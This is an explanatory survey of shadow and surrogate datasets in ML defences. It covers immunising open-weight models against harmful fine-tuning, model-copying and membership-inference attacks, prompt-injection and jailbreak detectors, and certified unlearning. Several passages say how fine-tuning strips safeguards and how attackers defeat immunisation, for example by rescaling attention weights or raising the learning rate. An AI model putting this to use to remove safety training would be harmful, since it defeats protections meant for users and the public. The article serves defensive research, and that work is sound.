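# Shadow and surrogate datasets: how a defender approximates an attacker's data when training a defence

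## What a defender cannot know about an attacker, and the data it uses instead

Developers use shadow and surrogate datasets as stand-ins for other data when they train a machine-learning model to resist attack. Shadow data stand in for whatever an attacker would use, such as harmful questions with harmful answers, or pictures someone might send to a paid image classifier in order to copy it. Surrogate data stand in for the data behind the model's legitimate work when a developer has deleted the originals, may not look at them, or lacks the resources to process them all. Many defences simulate an attack and change the model until the simulated attack fails, so developers need stand-ins because they must do this before they know who will attack or with what.

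In 2022 the Los Angeles artist Hollie Mengert found out that someone had trained an image generator on her online portfolio. According to Boing Boing's *illustrator discovers her art was used to train an ai art generator* (2022), a user called MysteryInc152 took Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download, and continued its training (fine-tuned it) on 32 of her illustrations. He then released the result under an open licence. Prompts containing her name then produced pictures that looked, at first glance, a lot like hers.

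A publisher that wanted to prevent this would have to act before release, because afterwards the weights are on other people's computers. It could not know which 32 pictures the stranger would choose, but it could collect its own pictures in the style, fine-tune a copy of its model on them, and alter the weights it is about to publish until that fine-tuning no longer works. This is usually called immunisation. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of these methods, with Van Gogh's paintings as the running example, and finds them unreliable. One of the things that weakens the protection is the stranger using different pictures from the publisher's.

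Some publishers simulate an attack only to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how the company fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using biology tasks curated by its staff and capture-the-flag security exercises. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Although OpenAI was not training a defence, its estimate has the same limitation as one, because it covers only attackers whose training data is about as good as OpenAI's.

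### Threat models and access

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, what it can do and what it knows. The common terms for what it knows are those of the US standards institute NIST (2025). A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and has at most query access, which lets it submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls somewhere between the two.

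Under NIST's definition, a white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model, so someone who has downloaded a model but never seen its training set is strictly a gray-box attacker. Researchers on fine-tuning defences instead use "white-box" for anyone who holds the weights, and this looser sense is more useful for released models.

The training loss is a number measuring how wrong a model's outputs are on a dataset. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters (its weights) to lower the loss. Fine-tuning is the same process starting from an already trained model, usually with far less data.

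A threat model should also specify how much computing power the attacker has. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, present a defence called TAR against an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power, for example enough for 500 fine-tuning steps. They justify the limit by arguing that anyone able to pay a large fraction of the original training cost could instead train a model without safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for such defences, instead takes the maximum damage over a wide range of attacks and settings. It counts an attack as a success only if the model stays broadly capable, since a model that agrees to every request but can't carry any of them out poses little threat. The "attacker" may also mean no harm, since developers can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they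 adapt it for an ordinary purpose.

Attackers who copy a model through its interface need a different description. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes describing them by a query budget (how many calls the attacker can make), a data budget (how many distinct prompts it has) and a profile of the interface. Separating the two budgets is sensible because an attacker with plenty of money but only a thousand relevant prompts can send each prompt many times and still be short of data.

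### One objective, two levels

Most of these defences solve some version of a single optimisation problem. Write $\theta$ for the parameters that the defender will release, $D_{\text{task}}$ for data on the protected task (the legitimate use that has to keep working), and $D_{\text{shadow}}$ for the shadow data. Let $A(\theta, D)$ be the model an attacker ends up with if it starts from $\theta$ and trains on $D$. The defender looks for

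$$\min_{\theta}\;\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{task}})\;-\;\lambda\, L_{\text{attack}}\big(A(\theta, D_{\text{shadow}});\, D_{\text{score}}\big).$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the protected task, which the defender wants to be low. $L_{\text{attack}}$ measures how badly the attacker's finished model performs the attacker's intended task on some scoring data $D_{\text{score}}$. The defender wants this loss to be high, so it has a minus sign. The positive number $\lambda$ sets how much performance on the protected task the defender will give up for resistance to the attack.

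The term $A(\theta, D_{\text{shadow}})$ contains a second optimisation, the inner problem, in which the attacker adjusts its own parameters to lower its own training loss. The defender's search for $\theta$ is the outer problem. In each round of the paintings example, the defender copies its current weights, fine-tunes the copy for a number of steps on the paintings it collected, and checks how well the copy renders the style. It then shifts the original weights slightly in a direction that would have made the copy worse at the style, while the task term corrects the shift if ordinary pictures get worse. The next round starts from the new weights.

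The defender uses shadow data in the inner problem, as the simulated attacker's training set, and uses task data only in the outer problem. If the original task data are missing, the defender uses surrogate data in $L_{\text{task}}$ instead. The scoring data are also used in the outer problem, and are often more shadow data.

The training objective needs both a term that preserves the model's capabilities and a term that simulates an attack. Tamirisa and colleagues remark that a defender could otherwise get excellent resistance by overwriting the model with noise. Without the simulated attack, the defender is only doing ordinary safety training, which a few steps of fine-tuning can remove.

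Tamirisa and colleagues use a weighted sum much like the one above and average it over several simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a defence called PATCHER, instead minimises the attack success rate (the share of test prompts on which the attack produces the result the attacker wants) while keeping usefulness above a set minimum. Li and colleagues add a requirement that is not in the formula above, that honest users should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

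$L_{\text{attack}}$ also doesn't have to be the attacker's own training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues used that loss, the simulated attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again, so an attacker could defeat the defence by training a little longer. They got better results by pushing the attacked model towards high entropy, so that it spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words. This held the simulated attacker back throughout its run.

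Model copying can be described in the same way, though the roles differ. *BODAME* (Mori, Nitanda and Takeda, 2021) considers a defender that keeps its true model $f$ private and serves a decoy $g_\theta$ instead. The attacker chooses inputs from a distribution $P$ and fits a copy $h_w$ to the decoy's outputs on them. Legitimate users draw their inputs from another distribution, $Q$. The defender wants $h_w$ to disagree with $f$ as much as possible on $Q$, while keeping the decoy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of $f$ on $Q$. The shadow data are a sample meant to resemble $P$.

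*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) considers a defender who cannot retrain anything and can only alter the probabilities its classifier returns. The inner problem reduces to estimating how one training step changes a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the unknown party training on those outputs.

In privacy defences, the attacker wants to learn a fact about the training data. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that sells access to a telemarketing model and does not want the buyer to work out what share of its customers default on their loans. The simulated attacker trains a separate attack model to guess that figure, and the bank adjusts $\theta$ to make the guess wrong while keeping the telemarketing model useful. Earlier defences of this type trained the attack model once and then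 froze it. Yang and colleagues argue that a real attacker would retrain the attack model after seeing the adjusted model, so they update it in every round, which makes $A$ depend on $\theta$ in the notation above.

The quantity that matters after release has the same form, but it depends on a real attacker who trains in their own way on their own data $D_{\text{real}}$, and the defender can never compute it. The difference between $D_{\text{shadow}}$ and $D_{\text{real}}$ is the approximation gap, and transfer is how much of the protection measured in rehearsal remains against the real attacker.

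### Same words, opposite meanings

The term "surrogate dataset" can mislead because some papers use it for an attacker's data and others for a model owner's. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the inputs that an attacker sends to the model it is copying. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses it for data held by a well-meaning model owner. The owner uses this data for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model. The data resembles a training set that the owner no longer has.

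The term "shadow" originally referred to something the attacker builds. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) wanted to tell whether a given record had been in a model's private training set. Their attacker trains "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data that resembles the private set, and studies how they behave on records inside and outside their own training data. Current privacy work still uses the term this way. In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026), the shadow dataset belongs to the attacker and shares no records with the target's training set. A defender who wants to simulate such an attacker has to build the same kind of dataset, so "shadow" can describe the defender's data too.

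| Field | Stand-in for the attacker's data | Data for the protected task |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning defences | "harmful proxy dataset" (Li and colleagues); "proxy dataset" (Tamirisa and colleagues) | "primary-task dataset" (Li and colleagues); also "proxy dataset" (Tamirisa and colleagues) |
| Model copying | "attacker's samples" (Mori and colleagues); the attacker's actual queries are a "surrogate dataset" in Truong and colleagues | samples from the defender's distribution (Mori and colleagues); "holdout set" (Ullah and Khojasteh) |
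| Privacy | "auxiliary dataset" (Yang and colleagues); "shadow training datasets" (Shokri and colleagues) | the provider's real "proprietary dataset" (Yang and colleagues) |
| Unlearning | none, as the owner simulates no attacker | "surrogate dataset" (Basaran and colleagues) |

The term "surrogate model" is even more ambiguous. It means the defender's decoy in Mori and colleagues' paper, the attacker's copy in Ullah and Khojasteh's, and a shadow model in Yang and colleagues'.

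### Data, model and procedure

A simulated attacker combines guesses about the real attacker's data, model and training procedure, and a defence can fail if any one of these guesses is wrong.

Even a defender who publishes a model's weights cannot be sure exactly which weights the attacker will fine-tune. Li and colleagues show that an attacker can first multiply some of the weight matrices in the model's attention layers by a constant and divide others by the same constant, so that the two changes cancel. The model computes exactly what it did before, but later fine-tuning acts more strongly through some matrices and more weakly through others. An attacker who copies a model can choose any architecture for the copy, so the defender's proxy student is a guess at that choice. Privacy researchers commonly assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture and builds shadow models to match.

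The attacker's procedure includes the optimiser, the number of steps, the loss function and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Even a small change can depart from what the defender assumed. In one of the variations that Li and colleagues test, the attacker only raises the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$. By contrast, Mori and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's loss function, hyperparameters, update rule and some of the starting values. In the version they can solve exactly, the defender also knows the attacker's input samples. They acknowledge that these assumptions are stronger than in earlier work, but justify them as a way to find the limits of defence.

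A defender can list plausible learning rates and optimisers and try them, and Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attack configurations. But nobody can list every set of pictures that would teach a model Van Gogh's style. Li and colleagues note that the defender has a finite sample of a harmful capability, and the attacker can collect another.

The choice of query data alone can also determine whether an attack works. Truong and colleagues copied an image classifier that was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Querying it with CIFAR-100, a similar collection from the same source, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. The best copy reached 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. When the target was a house-number classifier, however, completely random inputs produced a copy with over 84% accuracy,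 which they attribute to the task being simpler. How closely a defender has to guess the attacker's data therefore probably depends on what it is defending.

Researchers often avoid having to guess what data an attacker has. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* assumes in its mathematical analysis of PATCHER that the simulated and real attacks use the same dataset, though they can differ in their number of steps. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues split the 45,211 customer records of one Portuguese bank, giving 25,000 to the model's owner and the rest to the attacker. Yet they warn that an attacker who trains on one bank's customers may do badly against another bank's model, because the customers differ. For the same reason, a defender who simulates an attack with the wrong bank's customers may get a poor approximation of the real one.

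## Building shadow data: sources, splits and size

Attackers used shadow data before defenders did. The 2016 membership-inference attack by Shokri and colleagues needs only query access to the target model. It works because a model usually behaves differently on its training records than on new ones, and is often more confident about the training records. The attacker can't measure this difference on the target without already knowing some of the private records, so the attacker measures it on shadow models instead.

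### How the 2016 attack works

The attacker first gathers records with the same format as the private ones and a similar distribution. Shokri and colleagues assumed that none of these records is in the private set, because this is the hardest case for the attacker. The attacker draws several training sets from this pool and trains one shadow model on each. If the attacker knows the target model's architecture, the shadow models use the same one. If the target was trained by a commercial service, the attacker uses that service to train the shadow models too.

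The attacker then queries every shadow model with the records in that model's training set and an equal number of records outside it. Each answer is a list of probabilities, one per class. The attacker labels the answers "in" or "out" and trains one classifier per class to tell them apart. Finally, it sends the record it wants to test to the target model and runs the answer through the classifier for that record's class.

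Shadow models must behave like the target, and how well they do depends on the shadow data. Shokri and colleagues tried three ways of making this data without access to clean records from the same population.

An attacker with no data can synthesise records by querying the target. The attacker starts with a random record, changes some of its features at random, and keeps the change if the target's confidence that the record belongs to a chosen class does not fall. Once the target predicts that class with confidence above a threshold, the attacker adds the record to the collection with a probability equal to that confidence. For records showing which of 600 products a shopper had bought, this took an average of 156 queries per synthetic record. Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail for high-resolution images, where there are far more possible inputs.

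An attacker who knows some statistics about the population can instead draw each feature independently according to how common it is. This preserves each product's popularity but loses links between products, such as shoppers who buy nappies also buying baby food. The last method scrambled 10% or 20% of the features in real records to imitate data from a slightly different population.

The table gives the results against models trained on Google's service. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that really were members, and recall is the share of members the attack flagged. Half of the test records were members, so random guessing gives a precision of 0.5.

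| Target's data | Shadow data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Purchases | Synthesised by querying the target | 0.896 | 0.526 |
| Purchases | Synthesised from statistics | 0.795 | 0.991 |
| Locations visited | Real records | 0.678 | 0.98 |
| Locations visited | Real records, 10% of features scrambled | 0.666 | 0.99 |
| Locations visited | Real records, 20% of features scrambled | 0.613 | 1.00 |

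Scrambling 10% of the features barely reduced the attacker's advantage over guessing, but scrambling 20% removed more than a third of it. The records synthesised by querying gave good precision overall but missed nearly half of the members. Precision fell below 0.1 for a few classes, each of which made up less than 0.6% of the target's training set. Some had fewer than 30 records out of 10,000. The target was trained on too few examples of these shoppers to classify them with confidence, so the search had little to guide it towards them.

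### Shadow data from the wrong source

Later attacks are stronger, but most still weaken when the attacker's data come from a different source than the target's. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) train their models to copy the target's outputs, so they need about 10 models where leading attacks use 256. In one test, the target was a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker had only the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, a collection that combines pictures from CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet.

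The attack was noticeably weaker than with CIFAR-10 data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on members and non-members, fell only slightly. Most of the loss was in the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, which is the share of members the attack catches when it wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand. Privacy researchers give this figure a lot of weight because an attacker who is nearly certain about a few people can harm them, even if it is close to guessing about everyone else. Giving the attacker's models a different architecture from the target's had a much smaller effect. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports a similar drop for another attack when the data differ, again mostly at 0.1% false positives.

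*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found a larger effect within CINIC-10. It measured attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers mixed the collection's ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures before dividing them between target and attacker, four attacks scored between 0.60 and 0.67. When the target had the ImageNet pictures and the attacker had the CIFAR-10 pictures, all four fell to about 0.50. Combining repeated runs of the four attacks still gave an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80. It is hard to see why combining attacks that are each no better than guessing should work so well. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the combinations caught at most about 1% of members.

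Poor shadow data weaken a simulated attack, which makes a defence look strong. A developer that ran any one of these attacks on its ImageNet classifier using CIFAR-10 shadow data would measure an AUC of 0.50 and conclude that the model leaks nothing, but an attacker with better-matched data might do considerably better.

Shadow data can also lack a whole category. Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, consider auditors who want to find out whether a model was trained on images of child sexual abuse, but who can't legally hold such images to train shadow models. The researchers simulated this by removing one of CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories from the shadow data and then testing attacks on images in that category. At a 1% false positive rate, a standard shadow-model attack caught 1.4% of members on average, compared with 1% for guessing.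 A shadow model that has never seen a category gives it a probability of practically zero, so almost any confidence from the target model looks like a sign of membership. The researchers' alternative attack, which uses no shadow models, caught 3.8%. It trains one model to predict, from the image alone, how high the target's score would be if the image were not a member.

Shadow data from a different source doesn't always weaken the attack this much. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can query a model both before and after its owner removes someone's record. With shadow data from Instagram users in New York, the attack had an AUC of 0.944 against a New York model and 0.931 against a Los Angeles model. With CIFAR-10 shadow data, it scored 0.881 against a CIFAR-10 model and 0.813 against a model trained on STL10, another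 set of photographs. These comparisons change the target and keep the shadow data fixed, so part of each drop may be because one target is harder to attack than the other. The drops are still small, probably because comparing two versions of a model gives a much clearer signal than looking at one. The ordinary attack, which looks at only one version, scored just 0.49 to 0.63 on the same models.

### Where defenders get shadow data

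The simplest source is the defender's own data. The defender can reserve part of it before training the protected model, as Yang and colleagues did when they divided one bank's customers between the model's owner and the attacker. The reserved part has the right subject, format and mix of classes, so it is a good substitute for the data of an attacker who draws on the same population. But it lacks any features that would distinguish an outsider's data from the defender's. Reserving data also leaves less for training the model. Du and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 target on 10,000 of the 60,000 available images and kept the rest for testing and for the attacker. A company that wants to immunise a model against harmful fine-tuning may have nothing to reserve, since it probably didn't collect harmful examples for the model's ordinary training.

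Public collections give more variety. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 of them, 105,000 prompts in all, to train classifiers that recognise attacks on language models. The attacks include jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which place an attacker's instructions in material the model processes, such as an email. An attacker can download the same collections, so the approximation gap may be close to zero for one who simply reuses them. But published datasets contain only attacks someone has already collected, and each has its own formatting and style, which a classifier can learn instead of what makes a prompt dangerous.

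A defender can also create more data from what it has by cropping or rotating pictures, paraphrasing questions or adding noise. Some defences against model copying use such altered images to imitate an attacker's queries. This takes little effort and prepares the defence for small variations. However, the copies stay close to the originals, so they can't supply kinds of data the defender lacks, such as pictures of trucks when it has only photographs of cats.

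Synthetic data allow much more control. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built most of a 5,441-prompt dataset from 12 task templates and 48 short documents, inserting either a malicious or an innocent instruction into each prompt. Both kinds appear inside and after the quoted document, so a detector can't succeed by position alone. A rule that used only position was right 54.4% of the time. Akhi also wrote innocent prompts containing typical attack words, such as a question about how to ignore whitespace in a programming language. But synthetic data cover only what their author thought of. If the author generates them by querying a model, as Shokri and colleagues did, the data may also miss whatever that model handles poorly.

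Logs of observed queries come closest to an attacker's real data. A company that runs a paid interface can record what its customers send, and can train a copy of its model on one customer's queries to estimate how much they have revealed about the model. But a new service has no logs, and someone who downloads a model's weights never sends the company any queries. Logs also don't show which customers are attackers, so the defender has to guess, and will tend to pick out attacks it already knows how to recognise. Future attackers may also behave differently from past ones, especially once a defence gives them a reason to change.

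These sources have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. A developer could take known attacks from public collections, add synthetic examples of types that the collections lack, and keep logged attacks for testing.

### Quantity and variety

More shadow data helps up to a point. Chen and colleagues varied the number of records used for each shadow model in an attack on a model trained on census data. Increasing the number from 500 to 1,000 raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.83 for one version of the attack and from 0.73 to 0.86 for another, but increasing it to 10,000 brought no further improvement. Having little shadow data hurt more on ImageNet, which has many more categories. Thaker and colleagues' attack identified 9.0% of members at a 1% false positive rate when it used all of its data, an average of 401 images per category, and 3.9% when it used only 10 per category.

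The variety of attacks in the training data can matter more than the number of examples. Akhi left three attack types out of a detector's training data, including obfuscated prompts (written in code or backwards, for example) and instructions split into two pieces for the model to reassemble. Adding 24 examples of these two types raised performance on a test subset from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger training set nor a larger model made a comparable difference. A defender with a limited budget should therefore probably collect a few examples of each kind of attack it can think of before collecting thousands more of a kind it already has.

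How the defender divides records among its shadow models also matters. In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that attacks worked best when each shadow model was trained on its own random subset of the available data. Training several models on the same subset helped less, because it showed little about how a model's behaviour varies with its training data. The researchers also made extra shadow models by deleting random weights from existing ones, but attacks using these were less effective than attacks using the same number of separately trained models.

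### Two kinds of held-out data

Researchers use "held out" both for data excluded from the model's training and for data excluded from the defence's training, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank keeps 5,000 customers out of the training set of its telemarketing model. It can use them as shadow data for a privacy attack because the model was not trained on them. But if the bank then trains its defence on all 5,000, it has no customers left to test the defence on.

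Testing a membership-inference defence requires records that the protected model trained on, to serve as members, and records that it didn't train on, to serve as non-members. Testing an immunised language model mainly requires harmful examples that the defender didn't use for immunising.

### Splitting 10,000 examples

A developer who wants to immunise a language model and has 10,000 harmful questions and answers might use 6,000 to train the defence, 2,000 to tune it and 2,000 for a final test. The developer has to divide each part again, because every simulated attack needs some examples for the attacker to train on and others for scoring the result.

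| Part | For the attacker's training | For scoring | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence training | 5,000 | 1,000 | Changes the model's weights |
| Tuning | 1,500 | 500 | Chooses settings such as $\lambda$ and the number of simulated attack steps |
| Final test | 1,500 | 500 | Measures the finished defence once |

The final test needs examples that were not used for tuning. If the developer tries 20 settings and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate, that setting will usually have done well partly by luck, so its score will overstate how well the defence works. Measuring it again on fresh examples removes this bias. If the developer then changes the settings because the final result was disappointing, the final test examples have become tuning data too.

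The size of the scoring set limits the precision of the result. If the attack succeeds on 10% of 500 independent questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 500}$, or about 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 13%. With 100 questions, it would run from about 4% to 16%. Measuring rare events requires much larger sets. Thaker and colleagues did not report results at a 0.1% false positive rate for single image categories, because they had only 1,000 validation images per category, and 0.1% of those is one image.

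### Near-duplicates

The calculation above assumes that the questions are unrelated. Suppose the 10,000 examples are really 2,000 questions in five wordings each, which is common when people expand a dataset by paraphrasing. If the developer splits them at random, each of the other four wordings of a test question has a 60% chance of landing in the defence-training part. The chance that none of them lands there is $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, so about 97% of the test questions have a near-copy in the defence's training data.

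Suppose the attack succeeds on 5% of questions with such a near-copy and on 40% of entirely new ones. The measured success rate would be about 6%, although an attacker with new questions would succeed 40% of the time. The developer can prevent this by putting all five wordings of a question into the same part. The 500 scoring questions then come from only 100 families, and if the wordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the confidence interval is closer to the one for 100 questions. The estimate is less precise, but it measures how often the attack succeeds on new questions.

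Akhi's detector shows how misleading a random split can be. It scored 100% on a random tenth of its training pool, where 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. On a test with new documents, new instructions and the three attack types missing from training, it scored 75.5%. Labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0% on that test. The repeated openings were probably not the main reason for the difference, because the detector still caught every attack of the two types that involve a document, even with new wording. It caught only 18.2% of the obfuscated prompts. Every attack type in the random split's test portion was also in its training portion, so that split couldn't measure how well the detector handled types it hadn't been trained on.

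### Splitting by source

Removing near-duplicates doesn't help with data that share a source. When a developer splits one collection at random, both parts have the same mix of authors, topics and formatting, apart from chance differences. The test therefore measures how the defence performs on that collection, and a bigger collection only makes the measurement more precise. The individual attacks on CINIC-10 did better than guessing only when the researchers shuffled its two sources together. If they had tested only the shuffled data, they wouldn't have known that the attacks depended on the shuffling.

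Pooling many datasets and splitting the pool at random has the same problem. Fomin used 18 datasets to train and test a classifier that read a language model's internal activations. Its AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, with each fifth of the data used in turn as the test set, and 0.997 on official test sets from the same sources. When Fomin held out each whole dataset in turn for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912.

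A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only innocent prompts, so recognising the source is often enough to classify a prompt correctly. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, which also occurred on datasets that contain both. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, but none closed the gap.

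Deciding what counts as one source takes judgement. Fomin merged two of the datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, because both contain attempts to extract a password from a model with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Training on one and leaving out the other would have been little better than a random split.

If the 10,000 harmful questions came from five websites with 2,000 each, the developer could keep the same 6,000/2,000/2,000 split by training the defence on three sites, tuning it on the fourth and testing it on the fifth. Tuning on a separate site matters because settings chosen on familiar data may favour a defence that works only on that data. The test site may not be typical, though. For six of Fomin's datasets, those with official test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by between 1.2 and 25.4 percentage points. Repeating the process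 with each site as the test would be safer, but it means training the defence five times, which may be too expensive for a large language model.

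## Surrogate data for the task that must keep working

Training a model only to resist attack can make it useless, so the training also needs data to test whether the protected task still works.

Unlearning without such data can damage a language model's general usefulness. The simplest method, gradient ascent, only raises the model's loss on the text it should forget. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) used it to remove a Llama model's knowledge of certain real people and things. The model's score for remembering them fell from 80.1 to 8.1, but its score for general usefulness also fell, from 63.5 to 24.5.

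The usual remedy is a retain set, which contains examples that the model should still handle well. Defences against harmful fine-tuning also use one. On a benchmark about invented authors, adding a retain set raised usefulness from 0.45 to 0.63. On real people and things, it helped much less, raising usefulness from 24.5 to 28.0. A retain set therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays useful.

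### When the original data are missing

The best data for the protected task are usually the model's original training data, but the defender may not have them. Basaran and colleagues note that another organisation may have trained the model, the owner may have deleted old data to save space, or retention rules may forbid keeping them. A company could then receive a request to remove someone's record from a model after destroying the training set. A hospital may publish a model's weights but keep the patients' scans confidential.

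The substitute for the original data depends on the task. For a classifier, it may be a public dataset from a similar population or images generated from the model itself. For a language model, it is often a mixture. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines general text from Wikipedia with text close to what the model must forget, such as harmless academic writing when the target is hazardous knowledge. These sets are small compared with the original training data. *CURaTE* (2026) lists retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples for four benchmarks, but warns that collecting enough good examples can still take a lot of time.

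A small amount of general text seems to be enough to preserve a model's general knowledge. In *RA²* (2026), cutting the retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25, each repeated more often, lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, only from 56.6% to 56.0%.

Knowledge close to the deleted material is harder to preserve, and a general exam can miss the damage. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports an experiment that made a model forget facts about Steve Jobs's medical history. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam, barely changed, going from 58.0% to 58.2%. Its score on the most closely related questions it should still have answered correctly fell from 52% to 28%, while its score on the least related questions fell only from 78% to 73%. A defender with a limited budget should therefore probably spend most of it on examples of knowledge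 the model should keep that is closely related to what it must forget.

The model's own predictions can also replace a retain set. In a document to be forgotten, the words the model predicts least well tend to be names, dates and other specifics, while the rest is ordinary language. Hu and colleagues' method, SHRED, makes the model less likely to produce the specifics and trains it to keep its original predictions for the rest. On the real people and things, this reduced the memory score to 27.7 and kept usefulness at 56.5. But SHRED, too, damaged nearby knowledge. When Hu and colleagues used it to remove a set of news articles, the model's score on other news fell from 0.55 to 0.39, whereas a model retrained without the articles still scored 0.55.

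### Certified unlearning with a surrogate

For simple models, we can calculate how much is lost by using a surrogate in place of the original data. Basaran and colleagues consider an owner who must remove $m$ records from a model trained on $n$. The owner no longer has the remaining records, so cannot retrain on them. Certified unlearning instead moves the weights close to where retraining would have put them, then adds enough random noise to hide the difference.

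The trained weights are $w^*$, the weights that retraining would give are $w_r^*$, the records to remove are $D_u$, and the remaining records are $D_r$. The gradient $\nabla \ell(D, w)$ measures how the average loss on a dataset $D$ changes as each weight changes. The Hessian $H_D$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves.

A Newton update treats the loss as a perfectly quadratic bowl and jumps straight to the bottom. With the original data, the owner would compute

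$$w^* - H_{D_r}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(D_r, w^*).$$

The owner can work out the gradient without the missing data. Since $w^*$ minimises the loss on the full training set, the gradients of the removed and remaining records must cancel:

$$(n-m)\,\nabla \ell(D_r, w^*) + m\,\nabla \ell(D_u, w^*) = 0.$$

So the removed records are enough, and the person asking for deletion may be able to supply them again. Only the Hessian is missing. The owner calculates it on a surrogate dataset $D_s$ and subtracts the removed records' share, which gives the estimate $\hat H$ and the new weights $\hat w$:

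$$\hat H = \frac{n H_{D_s} - m H_{D_u}}{n-m}, \qquad \hat w = w^* + \frac{m}{n-m}\,\hat H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(D_u, w^*).$$

Finally, the owner adds Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the distance between $\hat w$ and $w_r^*$, while $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set the strength of the guarantee. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that retraining and adding the same noise does, plus $\delta$. The same bound holds with the two procedures swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody can reliably tell from the resulting model which procedure produced it.

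### The bound and its assumptions

If the surrogate has $n_s$ records, with $n_s$ no larger than $n$, Basaran and colleagues prove that the distance is at most

$$\Delta = \frac{2\gamma G m^2}{\alpha^3 n^2} + \lVert\nabla \ell(D_u, w^*)\rVert\;\frac{m\beta(n-n_s) + 2 m n_s \beta\,\mathrm{TV}}{(n\alpha - m\beta)(n_s\alpha - m\beta)}.$$

TV is the total variation distance between the source and surrogate distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

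The first part of the bound is the error of the Newton update, which would remain even with the original data. The second part is the error added by using surrogate data instead. It depends on total variation because one record can contribute a curvature of at most $\beta$, so changing the distribution can shift the average Hessian by at most $2\beta\,\mathrm{TV}$.

The proof assumes that the loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of movement in the weights, that its curvature is between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in every direction, and that the curvature changes at a rate of at most $\gamma$. Both datasets must contain more than $m\beta/\alpha$ records and be large enough for their average Hessians to be close to those of the populations they came from. The proof also assumes that the original training reached the exact minimum.

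The minimum curvature $\alpha$, called strong convexity, is the most restrictive of these conditions. It means that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Linear classifiers can satisfy it with suitable regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and so can a network replaced by a linear approximation around its trained weights. Ordinary deep networks don't satisfy it, because their losses have many valleys and flat directions.

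Suppose the source and surrogate each have 10,000 records, the owner removes 100, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1. The term for unequal sizes disappears, and the part that depends on distance becomes

$$\frac{2 \times 100 \times 10{,}000 \times 1}{(5{,}000-100)^2}\;\mathrm{TV}\;\lVert\nabla \ell(D_u, w^*)\rVert \approx 0.083 \times \mathrm{TV} \times \lVert\nabla \ell(D_u, w^*)\rVert.$$

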